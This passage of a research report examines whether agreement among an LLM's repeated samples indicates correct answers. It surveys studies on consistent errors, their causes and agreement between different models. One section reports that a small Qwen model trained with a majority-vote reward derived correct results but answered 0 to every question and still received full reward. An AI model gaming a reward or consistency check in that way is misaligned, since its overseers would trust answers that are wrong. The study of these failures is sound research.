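That difference is enough to make agreement evidence that an answer is correct. Agreement multiplies the odds of correctness by s/f, so whenever s exceeds f, an agreed answer is more likely to be correct than an average one, however many consistent errors there are. With s at 0.9 and f at 0.4, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25, and choosing only agreed answers halved the error rate on the easier set of questions, from 20% to 10%. Agreement doesn't prove that an answer is true, but that is no reason to ignore the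 evidence it provides.

There is good evidence that s usually exceeds f. The AUROC of 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues found for semantic entropy means that wrong answers usually came with more variation than correct ones. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan found a related pattern in mathematics, where the modal answer's lead, adjusted for sampling noise, was large on easy problems and tended to be smaller and more variable on hard ones, although the models had no access to the difficulty ratings. They call this an emergent form of calibration. This evidence is somewhat indirect because a hard problem isn't always answered wrongly. The method may also work better in mathematics than elsewhere, because a calculation can go wrong in many different ways.

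Test-time reinforcement learning uses agreement as a training signal. It rewards a model for giving the most common answer among its own samples, without using any correct answers. In simplified form, the training multiplies that answer's probability by a constant, then rescales all the probabilities so they sum to 1. If the constant is 2.72, the probability of the wrong answer in the earlier example rises from 0.55 to 0.77.

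Yet this training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single-answer accuracy on the 500 problems from 47% to 84%. Making the model more likely to give the answers it already gave most often could not have raised its accuracy much above 62%, the accuracy of its majority votes. The model presumably also learned something from the questions the majority got right that helped it answer the others, though some of the gain may come from writing answers in the expected format. Either way, the votes must have been a fairly good guide to the truth on those problems.

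None of this guarantees that s exceeds f on a new set of questions. Suppose the right answer to each question can take several forms with different meanings, while the usual wrong answer is a popular myth that the model always words the same way. If s were 0.5 and f were 0.6, then 400 of 800 correct answers and 120 of 200 wrong answers would come with agreement. Only 77% of the agreed answers would be correct, compared with 80% of all answers, so a system that showed only the agreed answers would be less accurate than one that ignored the score.

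## How often answers with high agreement are wrong

In tests on questions with known answers, about 1% to about 50% of high-agreement answers were wrong, depending on the test. Much of that variation comes from how hard the questions were for the model.

### GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 model responses that 53 students in a graduate computer science course collected for an assignment. The students used three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions mini and nano, and asked each question 50 times at temperature 1. About half of the questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The rest came from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Ding took the most common of the 50 answers as the model's answer and compared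 it with the reference answer.

Agreement and correctness had a positive rank correlation in all twelve conditions, but it was only between 0.20 (GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond) and 0.59 (mini on AIME). These correlations understate the relationship a little, because a score with many values can't reach a correlation of 1 with an outcome that is only right or wrong. If we ignore ties, 0.20 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.62, and 0.59 to about 0.87.

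The error rates on GPQA Diamond are easier to interpret. Three groups of students tested mini without step-by-step reasoning, so its row gives ranges.

| Model | Wrong, all answers | Share of answers with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48–49% | 59–67% | 36–43% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% |
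| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers were wrong 48% of the time (95% interval 40% to 56%). Withholding answers below the agreement threshold would remove 230 of every 1,000 and lower the error rate only from 52% to 48%. About 83% of right answers met the threshold, but so did 71% of wrong ones, so high agreement multiplied the odds of a correct answer by only 1.2. For mini with step-by-step reasoning, the factor was about 1.9.

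GPT-4.1 was no more accurate than mini on these questions, but its average agreement was higher (0.89 against 0.82). When most answers, right or wrong, have agreement near the maximum, the score does little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Many of these errors recurred when another student ran the same question with a different prompt. Ding called a question confidently wrong if agreement was at least 80% and at most 30% of the samples were correct. By that standard, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of the GPQA questions for every student who ran them, and on 50% for at least one student. Ding found that a minority of the questions seem to be ambiguous or to have the wrong reference answer, so the true error rate is probably somewhat below 48%.

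The data have other weaknesses. The students wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody logged which version of each model they used or when. Ding therefore reran 48 of the GPQA questions with a fixed prompt, logged versions and 20 samples per question. GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement than mini (0.89 against 0.82), and both got 48% of the questions right. The correlation between agreement and correctness was again lower for GPT-4.1 (0.35 against 0.41), but that gap could easily be chance with so few questions. The rerun therefore supports the finding that GPT-4.1 had higher agreement without being more accurate, but the evidence that its agreement also predicted correctness less well still comes mainly from the students' data.

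### Agreement on a letter

On a multiple-choice question, a model can consistently choose the letter C without consistently favoring the answer listed under it. To check for this, Ding took 48 GPQA questions, twelve for each correct letter, and drew 50 samples with the options in their original order and 50 in each of two random orders.

Mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% when the options were shuffled, and GPT-4.1's fell from 46% to 39%. The intervals overlap, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Mini's majority answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models chose D only about 15% of the time, whatever text it held, compared with 25% for an even spread. Some of the agreement therefore came from the position of the options, not their content. A system can guard against this by shuffling the options between samples and counting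 agreement on their content.

The wording of a question has a similar effect. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested four models on three sets of questions, with seven equivalent wordings of each question and five samples per wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, two answers were more likely to differ in correctness if they came from different wordings than if they came from the same one. For the small open model Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the rate was 17.2% across wordings and 6.6% within the same wording. So ten samples of one prompt can overstate how consistently a model answers the question.

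Answer order seems to matter much less for models that reason at length before answering, at least on questions they can solve. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight such models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. GPT-5 got 98.8% right with the answers in their original order and 98.7% with them shuffled, and only five questions changed between right and wrong. GPQA Diamond was far harder for GPT-4.1 than these questions were for GPT-5, and a model that can't work out an answer may be more likely to default to a particular letter.

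### Errors that never vary

Tan and colleagues counted consistent errors, which don't vary at all, unlike errors with 80% agreement. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many consistent errors or slightly more.

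They then tested whether common uncertainty scores could detect each kind of error. Each test set contained correct answers and only one kind of error, so the AUROC measures how well a score separates that kind of error from correct answers. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
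| P(True), asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier on the model's internal state, trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same classifier, trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |

Across four models and both question sets, semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on consistent errors, which is about the same as random guessing and often worse.

Much of that collapse follows from selecting errors that didn't vary. If every consistent error has zero entropy, it can tie with a correct answer but never have a higher uncertainty score. A tie counts as half in the AUROC, so if 92% of the correct answers also have zero entropy, the AUROC is 0.46. It is below 0.5 because the other 8% of correct answers have higher entropy than the errors.

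The declines in the other rows tell us more, because those methods had no part in selecting the errors. The model gives consistent errors higher token probabilities than other errors, and it is less likely to reject them when asked. They also look more like correct answers in its internal state. That state does still hold some useful information, since the classifier reached 0.79, but it needs labelled examples to learn from and did worse when those came from the other set of questions. (A second model can help too, as a later section explains.)

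Consistent errors can make up a large share of a model's confident mistakes. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that when assistant models gave a wrong answer with high confidence, repeated sampling produced the same false name 68.4% of the time. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models, which have not been trained as assistants, but only 0.51 on assistant models.

### A better model with fewer detectable errors

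Suppose a model makes 200 errors on 1,000 questions, of which 120 vary between samples and 80 are consistent. A newer model makes only 30 errors that vary, but it still makes 80 consistent ones. Its accuracy is higher, at 89% compared with 80%, but an agreement score can flag only 27% of its errors (30 of 110), compared with 60% (120 of 200) for the older model.

Suppose a system withholds every answer that varies. It would still let 80 errors through with either model. If all the correct answers come with agreement, 80 of the 880 answers shown from the older model would be wrong (9.1%), compared with 80 of the 970 shown from the newer one (8.2%). The overall error rate almost halves, but the error rate among high-agreement answers barely changes. Users still benefit, because the system withholds 30 answers instead of 120. But flags fall by three quarters, more than total errors do, so anyone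 who judges the model's safety by the number of flags would overestimate the improvement.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found something similar by switching reasoning on and off in two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. This comparison is cleaner than one between small and large models because the weights, prompt and sampling settings stay the same. Each model answered each of 1,171 questions, drawn from five sets, eight times.

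With reasoning on, the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average, but the remaining errors were more alike. The probability that two wrong answers to the same question were identical rose in all ten comparisons. It rose from 65% to 77% for the 8B model on GPQA Diamond, and from 30% to 49% for the 32B model on 500 competition mathematics problems. The increase was about the same when Althoubi compared only questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, so it didn't happen only because reasoning eliminated errors on the easier questions.

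However, not every strong model's errors are mostly consistent. On the law school test, GPT-5's first answer was wrong on 28 of the 1,037 questions, and a vote over five samples corrected 18 of them without making any correct answer wrong. At least 18 of the 28 errors therefore varied between samples, although Ku argues that frontier models' errors on this test are deterministic. For the open model DeepSeek-R1, a vote corrected only nine of about 30 errors. The mix of consistent and varying errors seems to depend on the model and the test, so the trend that Tan and colleagues found may not hold for every new model.

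### What the score is good for

GPT-5's results also show how reliable agreement can be on questions that suit the model. All five samples gave the same answer on 92.8% of the law school questions, or about 962. The majority answer was wrong on only ten questions in the whole set, so at most ten of the unanimous answers were wrong, which is about 1%. A single GPT-5 answer was wrong 2.7% of the time. (The models may have seen some of these questions in training, though they did about as well on a test that LSAT administrators released later.)

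In Althoubi's tests, agreement over eight samples was good at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. With reasoning on, its AUROC was 0.92 for the 8B model and 0.94 for the 32B model on the competition problems, and 0.81 and 0.83 on the other four sets. With reasoning off, the AUROC was slightly higher in every case. A combination of six confidence signals did no better than agreement alone on questions it had not been fitted to. *The Confidence Manifold* reports slightly higher average semantic entropy for wrong answers (0.115) than for correct ones (0.060) on common misconceptions, although semantic entropy is barely better than chance there.

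The score's weak results on GPQA Diamond are partly due to the multiple-choice format. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, and no score computed from its output can distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, got 39% of these questions right. If it either knows an answer or guesses evenly, 53% of its correct answers were lucky guesses, and Althoubi calculates that no such score could have an AUROC above 0.735. Agreement reached 0.605, which is poor, but less so against a limit of 0.735 than against a limit of 1.

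Agreement can also help decide how many samples to draw for each question. Ding simulated a system that stops sampling a question once the answers agree strongly enough. It averaged about 20 samples per question instead of 50, and its majority answers were just as accurate. For mini with step-by-step reasoning, it saved 82% of the samples. The decision to stop depends only on whether more samples are likely to change the majority answer, which agreement measures.

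Sending the doubtful questions to a bigger model worked less well. In another of Ding's simulations, a system passed low-agreement questions from nano to mini to GPT-4.1. At best it got 36% right, compared with 34% when it chose the questions at random and 40% when mini answered everything. Agreement was better than chance at picking which questions to pass on, but passing them on gained nothing because GPT-4.1 was no more accurate than mini. A search or a qualified person might well have been more useful.

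The score therefore tends to help most when a model's agreement varies widely and the doubtful answers go to something that can improve on them. It helped least for GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, where 77% of the answers already met the threshold.

### The models of late 2026

Most of these studies used models well behind the current ones. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index in September because the best models had saturated it. The 48% figure therefore isn't an estimate of how often a current frontier model's agreed answers are wrong. The rate would probably be far lower on the same questions, because the model would get most of them right. It could be high again on questions as hard for the newer model as GPQA Diamond was for GPT-4.1.

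Results on stated confidence give some reason to expect reasoning models to be better calibrated. On the lifespan questions from Michael and colleagues, the average stated confidence of five reasoning models was 53.5%, close to their true 54.2% chance of being right. For six models without extended reasoning, it was 66.5%, compared with a true chance of 52.8%. All eleven models date from 2024 and 2025. A model whose stated confidence is well calibrated can still repeat its errors.

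For current models, the available figures measure errors rather than agreement. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and lets them decline to answer. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Its published figures imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and mostly declined the rest.

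A model that declines some questions is answering selectively, and Fable and Carbon differ greatly in how well they do this. Leaving aside partial answers, about 24% of Fable's answers were wrong, compared with 7% of Carbon's. A user who wanted as many correct answers as possible would still prefer Fable. Models have improved rapidly on the test since it launched in late 2025. At launch, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis has since made the test harder by removing the questions that most models could answer.

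Models still occasionally get easy questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, grouped into families of four related ones. One prompt, for example, asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and at least one of four tries right in every family. But they got all four right in only 80.5% to 92.4% of the families. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra achieved the top figure, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

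These failures look more like random slips than consistent mistakes, which is encouraging for agreement scores because repeated sampling can catch slips. But the prompts within a family differ, so a model could fail one of them every time and pass the other three. It would have the same family score as a model that slips once at random, but only the second model's error would show up as disagreement between repeated samples.

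## Why a model repeats the same wrong answer

A model repeats a wrong answer when it assigns that answer nearly all the probability. Researchers have found several ways this can happen, mostly by changing one thing about a fairly small model and observing its answers. Tracing a particular error to its cause in a commercial model is much harder, because companies seldom publish the text they train on.

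### False and outdated training text

The simplest cause is that the training text contains factual errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that base models reproduce such errors, and that later training reduces some of them, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

Errors that follow a consistent rule seem to survive training better than random ones. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an error. A model that copied these frequencies would split its probability evenly between the two. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59% of its probability to the correct solutions. When the errors all followed one false rule for each type of problem, that share was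 49%, so the model did not favor the correct solutions.

One explanation is that a model can learn a consistent false rule as easily as a true one, but has to memorise random errors one by one. Krestnikov designed two experiments to confirm a version of this idea, but neither did. The models also favoured the truth over one false rule of a different kind, and they were tiny compared with commercial models. The contrast between random and consistent errors is real in this setting, but its cause is still unresolved.

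Models are also more likely to recall a fact the more often it appears in their training text, as *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of frequency directly by inventing pairs of people who shared certain facts and varying how often the training text linked a shared fact to one person rather than the other. All three models they trained came to favor the person linked to the fact more often, though the effect was about ten times as strong in one model as in another.

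A strong association can mislead a model even when the question contains enough information to rule out the wrong answer. In one example from Tong and colleagues, the model has to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The question describes a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. and was not associated with the act All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, but the model chose Clapton. The researchers suggest that the training text may link Clapton to the record label more strongly than it links Stewart.

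Medicine is an obvious place to look for outdated answers, because old findings have had longer to spread through the web. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) collects 512 questions on which Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, changed its conclusion. One is whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary tract infections in children. In 2011 the reviewers wanted better studies, but by 2019 they thought the drugs might reduce the risk a little.

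Eight models had to label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence, and they gave the outdated label 32% to 41% of the time. Random guessing among the three labels would give the outdated one 33% of the time, so these rates are weak evidence that the models had memorised old conclusions. Their explanations are stronger evidence, because the models often cited old reviews when explaining their wrong answers. Older reviews also came up more often than newer ones in the training text of OLMo 2, the only model whose training text was open to inspection. Each model answered only once, at temperature 0, so we don't know how often it would have repeated the outdated answer.

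Other evidence suggests that models aren't generally biased toward old medicine over new. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that models were much better at recalling current guidelines than superseded ones. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026), Zeng, Zhan and colleagues gave 14 models an old recommendation together with evidence from the new guideline. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, fully incorporated 77.9% of the 1,709 changes. Of the responses from the small model Qwen3-4B, 41.5% were incomplete but only 5.9% kept outdated content, so most of its failures were of other kinds, such as leaving out a condition. Outdated text probably causes some consistent medical errors, but these studies don't show how many.

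### Familiar words and intuitive answers

A model can also be consistently wrong because the text it is given lacks necessary information. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a distribution contract that defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in an exhibit. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. When asked whether this requirement covers a similar name that isn't on the list, GPT-5.6 Terra answered correctly with the definition and wrongly without it. The reporting clause contains no sign that the word has a special meaning. When Wu and Xiao had a program search contracts for relevant passages, it found the definition only 29% to 44% of the time.

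A controlled test of this cause used invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, with 761 multiple-choice questions. Without the definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 wrong. On 93 of those, all ten further samples repeated the same wrong answer. A majority vote corrected only 87 of the 229.

The errors were most common where a familiar word had a new meaning. On a matched set of questions, the error rate was 44% for redefined words, 25% for invented words and 15% for words with their usual meaning. The model seems to have used the meaning it already knew. If unfamiliarity were the problem, the invented words should have been the hardest. Giving the model the definition raised its accuracy from 70% to 97%, while an explanation it had written from its own knowledge raised accuracy only to 71%.

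Supplying the missing information removed most of the errors, which is unusually direct evidence that its absence caused them. The evidence is weaker for real contracts, where supplying the definition fixed only about half of the errors. The contract answer keys are also less certain, because a model drafted them and two other models both accepted the key for only 13 of the 20 questions they checked.

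A model may also repeat a wrong answer when the truth is counter-intuitive. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) asked models to predict the results of policy studies. On one group of counter-intuitive cases, a vote over ten repetitions raised accuracy only from 69% to 71.9%. In one of the hardest cases, about fines at daycare centres, the models were right 39% of the time. The paper attributes such errors to "stable but incorrect causal beliefs". That is plausible, since people write down the intuitive view more often, but the voting result shows only that the errors are stable.

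### Training that narrows the answers

After a model learns from ordinary text, developers train it further to follow instructions or solve problems. This post-training can make its answers more alike without making them more accurate.

*Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (Jukić and Titov, 2026) studies a method in which a model learns from a copy of itself that is given the worked solution. The copy is confident because it has the answer. The model learns to imitate that confidence, but it won't have the solution when it answers new questions.

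With a standard version of this method, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 61% to 84% on problems like those in its training, but fell from 52% to 44% on other mathematics tests. Agreement also became a misleading sign of accuracy. Jukić and Titov drew 16 samples for each problem in the other tests. Among problems where more than 60% of the samples agreed, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 53% to 43% as agreement rose.

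They then changed the method to give the copy less influence where the model found the copy's choices improbable, and to keep the model from drifting too quickly from its recent state. Accuracy on the other tests rose to 60.5%, and the majority answer's accuracy increased with agreement, from 60% to 89%. Both versions started from the same model and used the same problems, so whether post-training makes agreement less trustworthy must depend on the training method.

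It is less clear how far this explains the errors of commercial assistants. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that more self-consistent models tended to repeat more of a set of known medical mistakes, after controlling for their medical knowledge. But a model's self-consistency on a topic didn't predict how often it repeated mistakes on that topic. The way each model was trained could explain this pattern, but a correlation between models could have many other explanations.

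### Majority votes as a reward

Training that uses majority votes as the reward directly encourages agreement. In the simplified version described earlier, one round raised the wrong answer's probability from 0.55 to 0.77. After five rounds, that probability would be above 0.99, and the right answer's probability would have fallen from 0.35 to about 0.004. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

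*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model trained on science questions with a reward for agreement among its samples. On a question about preparing a sucrose solution, the model correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sucrose were needed, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel after deriving the right result. Every sample agreed, so the model received the full reward and would also have had a perfect agreement score.

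Some runs go less badly wrong. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained a Qwen model on problems from the AIME competition. The share of samples giving the majority answer quickly rose to its limit, and accuracy then levelled off. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), accuracy improved for a while, then collapsed at about the time the reward suddenly jumped.

These results seem to conflict with the earlier one in which the same kind of reward raised a model's accuracy from 47% to 84%. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Each training step combines the rewards from many questions, so the effect of errors in those rewards depends on whether they have something in common. Unrelated errors may largely cancel out, while the correct votes all reward sound reasoning. A habit such as answering 0 to everything would not cancel out, because it earns a reward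 on every question.

Chance may also play a part. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes the training on each question as a race between the leading answers that is decided early and partly at random. Developers have proposed safeguards, such as ignoring uncertain votes. But *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), which surveys these safeguards, points out that the reward still depends on the model's own answers. Researchers have established that this training can produce consistent errors, but they still can't say in general when it will.

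### The same model with reasoning on and off

Reasoning before answering can also make wrong answers more alike, as we saw in Althoubi's comparison of two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. The full study covers 74,944 samples, half of them from these two models. It measures how alike the wrong answers are with a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from the samples for one question are the same. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give the particular wrong answer a, the index is

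C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

where the sum runs over all the different wrong answers. Suppose six of eight samples are wrong, and four of them say 12 while two say 15. The index is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or 0.47. It would be 1 if all six were the same and 0 if they were all different. The table gives its average over the questions with at least two wrong samples.

| Questions | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
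|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (competition problems) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (competition problems) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

If reasoning made no difference, all ten comparisons would show a rise by chance about once in a thousand times. That slightly overstates the evidence, because the same two models appear in every row. Some comparisons have few qualifying questions, and four of the ten intervals include zero. The evidence is the consistent direction, which also held in all nine comparisons that had enough questions with at least two errors in both modes.

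On MATH-500, the 8B model gave 522 different answers with reasoning off and 339 with it on. On the multiple-choice tests, it used every option in both modes, but its errors were more concentrated on one option with reasoning on. A fixed bias toward one letter can't explain the difference, since the weights and the prompt were the same in both modes.

This should make voting less useful, but reasoning also makes the questions where voting matters most rarer, which roughly cancels out the loss. These are questions where fewer than half of the samples are right, and as we saw, reasoning makes them rarer by a factor of 2.7 on average. Althoubi also compared four reasoning models with four non-reasoning models, counting each Qwen3 mode as a separate model. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups. When only a minority of the samples were right,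 voting still produced the right answer 10% of the time for the reasoning models and 14% for the others, a difference that could be chance.

The comparison shows that switching on reasoning makes these two models' errors more alike, but not why. Althoubi suggests that the chain of reasoning may commit the model to an answer before the model writes it. This would fit the odd result that a higher probability for the 8B model's final answer was a sign that the answer was wrong with reasoning on, but right with reasoning off.

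### How much a stable preference explains

In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the agreement on wrong answers comes from a stable preference for one wrong answer. They used Ding's sets of 50 answers because several students had often put the same question to the same model. For each set with a wrong majority, they estimated the model's preferences from the other students' sets. They then simulated independent draws with those preferences and measured how strongly the simulated wrong majorities agreed.

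When GPT-4.1's majority answer on GPQA Diamond was wrong, about 86% of the samples agreed on it. If the model had spread its errors evenly over the wrong options, about 38% would have agreed. The simulation gave 79%, so a stable preference accounts for about 92% of the observed agreement. Across the GPT-4.1 models, this share was 81% to 93% on GPQA Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME. For five open-weight models, which Zhang and colleagues sampled themselves, it was nearly 100% on both tests.

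Ding's students wrote their own prompts, while every open model got one fixed prompt, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the model from that of the procedure. The results therefore don't establish that GPT-4.1 has an extra source of error that the open models lack. When Zhang and colleagues let the simulated preferences vary from one set of answers to the next, the simulation more than accounted for the missing agreement on AIME.

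Different prompts therefore seem the most likely explanation. With a fixed prompt, samples are independent draws from one distribution, so a stable preference should explain nearly all of their agreement, as it did for the open models. The result supports the view that a model repeats an error because it prefers one wrong answer to that question. It doesn't show where the preference came from. The source could be false text, post-training or, as Ding's shuffled options showed, an answer's position on the list.

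### Agreement before the reasoning is finished

Sometimes repeated answers agree before the model has worked out its final answer. Some systems save money by interrupting a model's reasoning at intervals, asking for its answer so far, and stopping once several answers match. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, examined 134 cases in which the matching answers were wrong. Two people labelled each case.

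| What the matching wrong answers were | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Answers on which the model had not converged | 56.7% |
| Results of the format in which it had to answer | 18.7% |
| Wrong answers on which it had genuinely settled | 24.6% |

In one case, the model answered 37 ten times in a row. A rule that required three matching answers would have stopped it there, but the model kept reasoning and reached the correct answer, 46. Mo and colleagues think that many early answers are placeholders, which the model gives only because it has to say something. To test this, they interrupted the same reasoning at the same point with two differently worded requests for an answer. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning, but only 16% of the time in the final third.

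The 134 cases come from one small model on one set of mathematics problems, with a tight limit on length, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. The answers also all come from a single chain of reasoning. Agreement between them differs from agreement between separate samples that each ran to the end, and the 56.7% doesn't measure how often ordinary consistent errors are placeholders.

Stopping early still made the model much less accurate. In a larger test of the same model, with 1,500 chains of reasoning, the first answer to come up three times in a row was right about half the time. When the model finished its reasoning, it was right 91% of the time.

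## When different models agree

A second model was trained separately, so it might not repeat a mistake that the first one learned, and its agreement could be better evidence than another sample from the first. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured the correlation between errors on five sets of mathematics and science questions. The correlation is 0 if an error in one answer makes an error in the other no more likely, and 1 if both answers are always right or wrong together. It averaged 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between different models in the Qwen family, and 0.47 between models from four different companies.

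Suppose every answer has a 20% chance of being wrong. If errors were independent, a second answer would still be wrong 20% of the time when the first was wrong. With the correlation of 0.68 for a second sample from the same model, it would be wrong 74% of the time, and with the correlation of 0.47 for a second model, 58%. A second model's errors are therefore less correlated with the first answer's, but still far from independent. Changing companies seems to matter less than changing models. Without one set of only 30 competition problems, the average correlations for the Qwen family and for the four companies would be the same.

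These correlations count an error as shared whenever both models are wrong, even if their answers differ. Different wrong answers show up as disagreement, but an agreement score can't detect an error when both models give the same wrong answer.

### Shared errors, out of how many?

Estimates of how often different models make the same error seem to conflict badly. Tan and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that pairs of models chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time in a set of 71 models, and 42% of the time in a set of 349.

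The two studies use different denominators. Tan and colleagues divide by all of Qwen's consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama got right, while Kim and colleagues divide by only the questions that both models got wrong. Ding also used the second denominator in an exploratory comparison of GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions.

| Models compared | Questions counted | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
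|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.1 70B | All of Qwen's consistent errors | 9.6% | Not reported |
| Pairs from 71 models | Both wrong, four options | 60% | 33% |
| Pairs from 349 models | Both wrong, mostly ten options | 42% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Both wrong (15 questions) | 67% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Both wrong (14 questions) | 71% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 | Both wrong (12 questions) | 50% | 27% |

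Ding's chance figures account for each model's tendency to favor certain letters. The result for Opus could still be luck, and the samples are tiny. Ding also drew only ten answers per question from the Claude models and couldn't control their temperature. All four models got six of the 46 questions wrong, and some of those questions may have faulty reference answers.

A low and a high figure for shared errors can both be right if they are measured over different sets of questions. Suppose one model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong. A second model answers 150 of those 200 correctly, and on 30 of the other 50 it gives the same wrong answer as the first. The models then agree on 60% of the questions that both got wrong, but the second model repeats only 15% of the first model's errors.

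Bayes' rule requires the 15%, which is the chance that the second model agrees with the first when the first is wrong. If the second model also agrees with 720 of the first model's 800 right answers, the two agree 750 times, and 30 of those answers, or 4%, are wrong. Using the 60% by mistake would give 120 wrong answers out of 840, or 14%.

This makes the result from Tan and colleagues fairly encouraging. More samples from Qwen would almost never expose its consistent errors, while Llama gave a different answer, or at least gave inconsistent answers, on about 90% of them. But the result comes from one pair of older models, and other pairs may share more errors.

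### Why models from different companies make the same mistakes

Companies train their models on much of the same public text, so the models can pick up the same errors from it. The companies also use similar designs and training methods. In the set of 349 models, Kim and colleagues found that agreement on wrong answers was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture.

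More accurate models also shared more of their errors. In the set of 71 models, the estimated rate of shared errors for two models from different companies was 60% if both had average accuracy and 74% if both were one standard deviation above average. This may partly be because the errors that accurate models still make are concentrated on questions with a very tempting wrong option or a mistaken reference answer.

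Models can also share a method. Liu examined all six GPQA questions on which models from four companies unanimously gave an answer marked wrong. Two of the answers were in fact correct but in a different format from the reference. On another question, all four models set up a calculation about a particle accelerator in the same way and got 2,500 revolutions, where the reference answer is 3,536. On a chemistry question, they all gave an energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole, and the reference answer was the same quantity per gram. (A chemist might not call that an error.)

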